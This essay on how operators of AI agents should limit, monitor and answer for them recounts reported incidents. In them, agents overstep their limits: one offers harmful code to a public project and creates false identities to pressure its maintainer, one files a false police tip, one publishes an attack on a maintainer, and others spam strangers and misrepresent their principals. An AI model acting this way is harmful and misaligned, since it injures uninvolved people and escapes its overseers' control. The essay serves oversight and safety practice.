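In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a cybersecurity exercise with internet access switched on and the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. The exercise wasn't meant to study how agents deal with strangers, but AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, the agent offered harmful code to a public software project and created several false identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

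AISI ended all the runs within an hour of its first alert on 28 July. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and the alert came from general security monitoring of network traffic, which was not designed to watch the evaluation. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on someone being vigilant.

Ten days before that alert, another agent submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and one of those pages belonged to the police site. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder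 website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

Anthropic described this and similar incidents on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That is the safest response when a test doesn't need the real internet, and inventing practice tasks hardly needs it. AISI chose finer controls over what its agents can reach, to keep some realism. Neither approach would suit the AI Village, whose agents are supposed to organise events and run shops.

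### Does stepping in spoil the observation?

There is a good case for watching agents without correcting them. Companies and hobbyists will release agents whatever researchers do, and a laboratory test may miss how an agent behaves over weeks on real websites. In *My pitch for the AI Village*, a donor who gave the project $100,000 called it a qualitative benchmark of what agents can do and tend to do in the real world. If Binksmith had corrected every mistake, the results would have reflected his corrections as well as the agents' own behavior.

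An operator can usually see what an agent would do without letting the action go through. If a program holds back the agent's email to Pike, the organisers still learn that the agent chose to write to him, where it got his address and what it wrote. The matplotlib operator could have learned the same way that the agent had drafted an attack on Shambaugh, a maintainer, and he would never have seen it.

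Tekofsky found, for example, that the agents had invented most of the email addresses, so only a few dozen of the roughly 300 emails reached anybody. The undelivered emails were just as useful as evidence that the agents embellished. The false claims about Heifer did grow out of a real reply, the charity's refusal, but the organisers could have let one approved email through and held the rest.

An operator who holds back an agent's messages can't see how the recipient would have reacted or what the agent would have done next. Telling the agent that someone reviews its messages may also change what it writes. The operator can reduce this effect by not telling it, though its behaviour may still change eventually if it never gets an answer. To study how recipients react, the operator needs volunteers.

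Even when an operator doesn't intervene, an agent's behaviour depends on the model, instructions, goal and accounts that somebody chose for it. The Village agents, for example, wrote to strangers because Binksmith had asked for kindness towards "a variety of different humans". An operator who arranged the conditions under which an agent writes to people can't disclaim responsibility for the result by saying she merely observed it.

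### Who carries the risk

The matplotlib operator's precautions protected the operator fairly well but did not protect Shambaugh. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, so it couldn't leak the operator's personal data. The operator also used models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. A sandbox confines an agent to a space where its mistakes are harmless, and AI Weirdness points out that an agent that can send real emails or post on other people's sites is no longer in one.

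Shambaugh had agreed to review code unpaid, but he hadn't agreed to have an agent research him and write about his character. Matplotlib had already refused through its rule about human involvement, so the operator can't say the project left the question open. The police site invited tips from strangers, but only those who knew something about a murder.

Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes an experiment in which the organisers of a month-long community event gave participants agents to help them find their way around it and meet people. Agents can cause trouble in that setting too, but the participants bore most of the risk and got most of the benefit, and they had at least joined an event where agents were part of the experiment.

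An operator may wait longer before stepping in if she can undo the harm. A recipient can delete a thank-you email. Binksmith thought the time wasted by the Christmas emails would be "pretty minimal", and for each recipient he was probably right, but other operators reason the same way. In *Laying it on thick*, Sloan (2026) describes a sharp rise in tailored emails about people's projects. He thinks people produce them by asking an AI to find 500 writers or video makers and write to each one. If 200 people do that and the same writer is on every list, she gets 200 messages.

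A published accusation is much harder to reverse. Shambaugh reports that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its post. The news site Ars Technica then published an article containing quotations that an AI had made up and attributed to him. It took the article down and admitted the error, but by then people could copy falsehoods about him from both the post and the article. Shambaugh worries about what other agents will conclude when they search for his name.

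The harmful code in AISI's test might have been the hardest to undo. If the maintainer had accepted it, it could have spread to people who use the software without knowing who maintains it.

An operator who isn't sure whether a post will hurt somebody should pause the agent. Pausing is nearly always reversible, and an unnecessary pause loses only some hours of observation. Letting a harmful post go out is a much worse mistake, and the harm falls on someone else.

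### Networks meant for agents

On Moltbook, an account that posts fifty times a day is read mostly by other agents. Their operators chose to enroll them, and the agents' posts don't arrive in anyone's email. That makes it easier to defend letting agents run freely there than on matplotlib's pages. An operator who only wants to see how agents talk to each other should start on a site like Moltbook.

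Anyone can read a forum built for AI agents, and people probably direct some of the accounts, although UVA Today's *Is a new AI social media platform the start of a robotic uprising?* describes one such site as a way for agents to communicate "without human interference". Agents also write about people who aren't on the site. In the study of an AI-only network that Lucia cites, nearly all the outside accounts that agents mentioned were invented, but about 400 mentions pointed to real ones. A false accusation can hurt a real person even if only agents read it at first. *Agents of Chaos*, a collection of eleven case studies, includes one in which agents passed libellous claims to one another.

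What happens on these networks can also have effects elsewhere. The operator of the matplotlib agent said it had spent some time on Moltbook early on. The agent could edit its own instructions, and the operator didn't know when certain lines had been added. Nobody has shown that Moltbook made the agent more combative, but an operator who moves an agent from a rowdy forum to a public one should reread its instructions and memory first. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left.

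An operator on an agent-only network can relax the limits on how much the agent posts and whom it answers. She still needs to follow the rules about naming people and be as easy to reach as on a network for people, because someone who finds a false story about herself on Moltbook can't join to reply.

### Rules for Saltmouth Boats Bot

Joan should settle her rules before she starts the agent, and build as many as she can into the program around the model rather than the instructions. AISI's follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, shows why. When the researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, it attacked just as often. When they asked it separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. Joan still needs instructions for what the program can't block. Willison first thought that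 the Village should simply have cut off the agents' email, then realised that an agent with a browser could open an account elsewhere, so the organisers also had to tell the agents not to write to strangers.

**Limits on volume and contact.** Suppose each message from Joan's agent has an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of seriously hurting somebody. At 1,200 posts and replies a month, the chance of at least one such message is 1 − 0.9995¹²⁰⁰, or about 45%. Capping the agent at 300 a month lowers it to 14%. The true rate is unknown, and a cap doesn't improve any individual message, but it also leaves Joan fewer messages to check. She should set a separate limit on how many people the agent contacts first, and for a ferry account it should be zero. In the Village, a limit of five unsolicited emails for the whole group would have let the organisers see how recipients responded before the agents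 had written to hundreds.

**An operator must approve any post that names or addresses a private person before the agent publishes it.** This adds little work, because most of the agent's posts concern timetables. Joan needs to read only the few that name a deckhand, answer an accusation or start a conversation with somebody new. The matplotlib agent was already telling its operator when people commented on its work, and the operator told it not to ask. If the operator had required it to wait for approval, Shambaugh's name would probably have stayed in a draft. But approval only helps if the reviewer is willing to refuse, as the Zurich experiment showed.

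**An operator must give people a way to contact a person.** Shambaugh had nobody to ask for a correction while the operator was anonymous. If the agent's blog had listed a working address that the operator read every day, the operator might have taken the attack down within hours, and could have kept their name private. The agent's own inbox isn't enough. Dan Abramov, another developer who got a Christmas email, had to ask the agent that emailed him to tell the rest of the Village that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'".

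The contact should also make clear who is responsible. Willison noticed that people blamed Anthropic for the emails because the emails were signed with its model's name, though the company had no part in the experiment. *Tagged for OEG Connect* describes a recipient at an education organisation who visited the Village's site and still couldn't tell whether the agents had acted independently. Joan's agent should sign its messages "run by Joan", with her address, not the name of whichever model she rents.

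**Logs.** Joan needs a record of what the agent read, what it sent and to whom, which instructions were in force, and what she approved. Shambaugh had records only of the agent's activity on GitHub, so he had to estimate the odds that the operator ordered the attack from clues like the shape of the apostrophes. Complete logs could have shown whether the operator ordered it, if someone other than the operator could confirm they were genuine.

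Logs are only useful if someone searches them. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and reported three in July. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January. Joan can read her records in one evening a week. They will also contain what commuters tell the agent, so she should restrict access to them and delete them after a fixed time. The Village warned in its emails that conversations with its agents would be published by default, which is unfair to someone who only wants to reply and ask them to stop.

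An operator should write down stopping rules before starting the agent, because an agent becomes more interesting to watch as it goes wrong. Shambaugh suspects that the operator of the agent that attacked him was too curious about the outcome to switch it off. Joan might decide that her agent stops if it gives two wrong sailing times in a day, if anyone objects to being named, if it messages someone who hasn't written to it, or if she hasn't checked it for 48 hours. Once it stops, only she can restart it.

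A rule of this kind could have changed AISI's test more than any other. If the program had ended a run as soon as the agent tried to contact a person outside the exercise, the maintainer would not have faced the campaign, and AISI would still have known that the agent had tried. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an existing automatic stop, a program that detects a model trying to escape a test or unexpectedly getting internet access, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It will presumably miss some cases and stop some harmless runs, which is tolerable in a test.

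The AI Village's organisers could have set a gentler rule. They had said that an act of kindness counted only if the recipient confirmed it, so they could have stopped the emails if fewer than, say, two of the first twenty recipients replied warmly. The record of the week includes one confirmed positive response, from a woman with a chair-caning business.

An operator must correct an agent's errors promptly. The false tip that Anthropic's agent submitted on 18 July did little damage because a filter caught it. If a detective had taken it seriously, an investigation could have followed a false lead for most of the 81 days before the company called, and a family might have heard that there was news. Someone reading the agent's submissions each evening would have found the tip that day and told the police the next morning.

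A correction has to reach the people who saw the mistake. If Saltmouth Boats Bot announces a sailing that doesn't exist, Joan should correct the original post, reply to everyone who asked about it, and leave a note saying what was wrong. She should write any apology herself. The matplotlib agent posted its own apology but left its attack online, so the apology was of little use to the person attacked.

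Removing harmful material can conflict with keeping evidence. AISI worked with GitHub to take down what its agent had left behind and to notify the people the agent had dealt with. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the account that had attacked him, to preserve a public record. Both requests were reasonable. Harmful code shouldn't stay where somebody might run it, so the operator should save a private copy and remove the public one. If the material is an accusation, the person accused should decide whether it is deleted or stays up with a correction at the top.

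**Public reporting.** In its report, AISI lists its own mistakes, including that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and hadn't reconsidered soon enough. That is more useful to other operators than an assurance that the problem is fixed. Prompt reporting also helps. The false tip came a week before AISI's agents began contacting strangers. If Anthropic had noticed it and told other testers immediately, AISI would have had a few days to consider whether its own agents could do something similar, though it might not have acted on the warning. Joan can report on a much smaller scale by posting a monthly list of the agent's errors and what she changed.

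These duties take Joan perhaps a few hours a week. If she doesn't have the time, she can run the timetable script instead, which won't message strangers or generate opinions about a deckhand.

### When the agent uses its owner's account

The operator is harder to identify when a personal agent posts as its user. Matt Robb asked Muse to sell a keyboard, and the buyer saw only Robb's name. But Meta built the agent, decided when it would ask for permission and ran the marketplace where the sale took place.

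The user should be the first to answer to anyone the agent affects, because the user is the one that person can find. X's rules also hold users responsible for what their accounts do. Robb therefore owed the buyer an explanation and an apology, even though he didn't know that Muse had sent anyone to his house. But he deserves little blame, because he had asked for something ordinary and Muse should have checked with him before giving out his address.

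Someone who asks an agent to send 500 promotional emails from his own account, as in Sloan's example, can't claim to be surprised when the recipients are annoyed, because the agent is doing what he told it to. A user should also bear more of the blame if he turns off the requests for approval, or sees the agent misbehave and lets it continue.

Developers ought to bear the cost when an agent exceeds its instructions or breaks a promise the developer has made about it, because they choose the defaults and can fix a fault for every user at once. If the keyboard buyer had made a long drive for nothing, it would have been fairer for Meta to compensate the buyer than for Robb to do so. A developer can't avoid liability by saying that the agent acted on its own. Air Canada suggested something similar in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after its chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong advice about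 refunds. It suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a British Columbia tribunal rejected the idea and ordered the airline to pay. The case concerned a company's own chatbot, so it doesn't settle how a user and a developer should divide the cost, but it supports the view that some person or company must pay.

Holding the developer responsible works less well for free software. OpenClaw's developers can't see what each user does with it or recall a copy, and the companies that supplied the matplotlib agent's models each saw only part of its activity. Someone who assembles an agent from such parts makes most of the choices that Meta makes for a Muse user, and so takes on most of the responsibility. OpenClaw's developers are still responsible for what they ship, including standard instructions that invite the agent to rewrite its own personality file. A more cautious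 default would require the user's approval first.

A platform that only hosts the account has less control over what the agent writes. But it knows which account sent a message, and it can pass on a complaint, suspend the account or preserve the evidence when nobody else can reach the operator. Its responsibility grows once someone reports the problem to it. Meta has a weaker claim to have been only the host, because it was also the developer.

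None of this can be done unless people can tell afterwards which messages the agent wrote. *Agents of Chaos* reports repeated cases of agents misrepresenting their humans' intentions and their own authority, so people can't rely on the agent's account alone. Muse should keep a list of the messages it sent in Robb's name, mark which ones he approved, show him the list without being asked, and give him a quick way to withdraw an offer.
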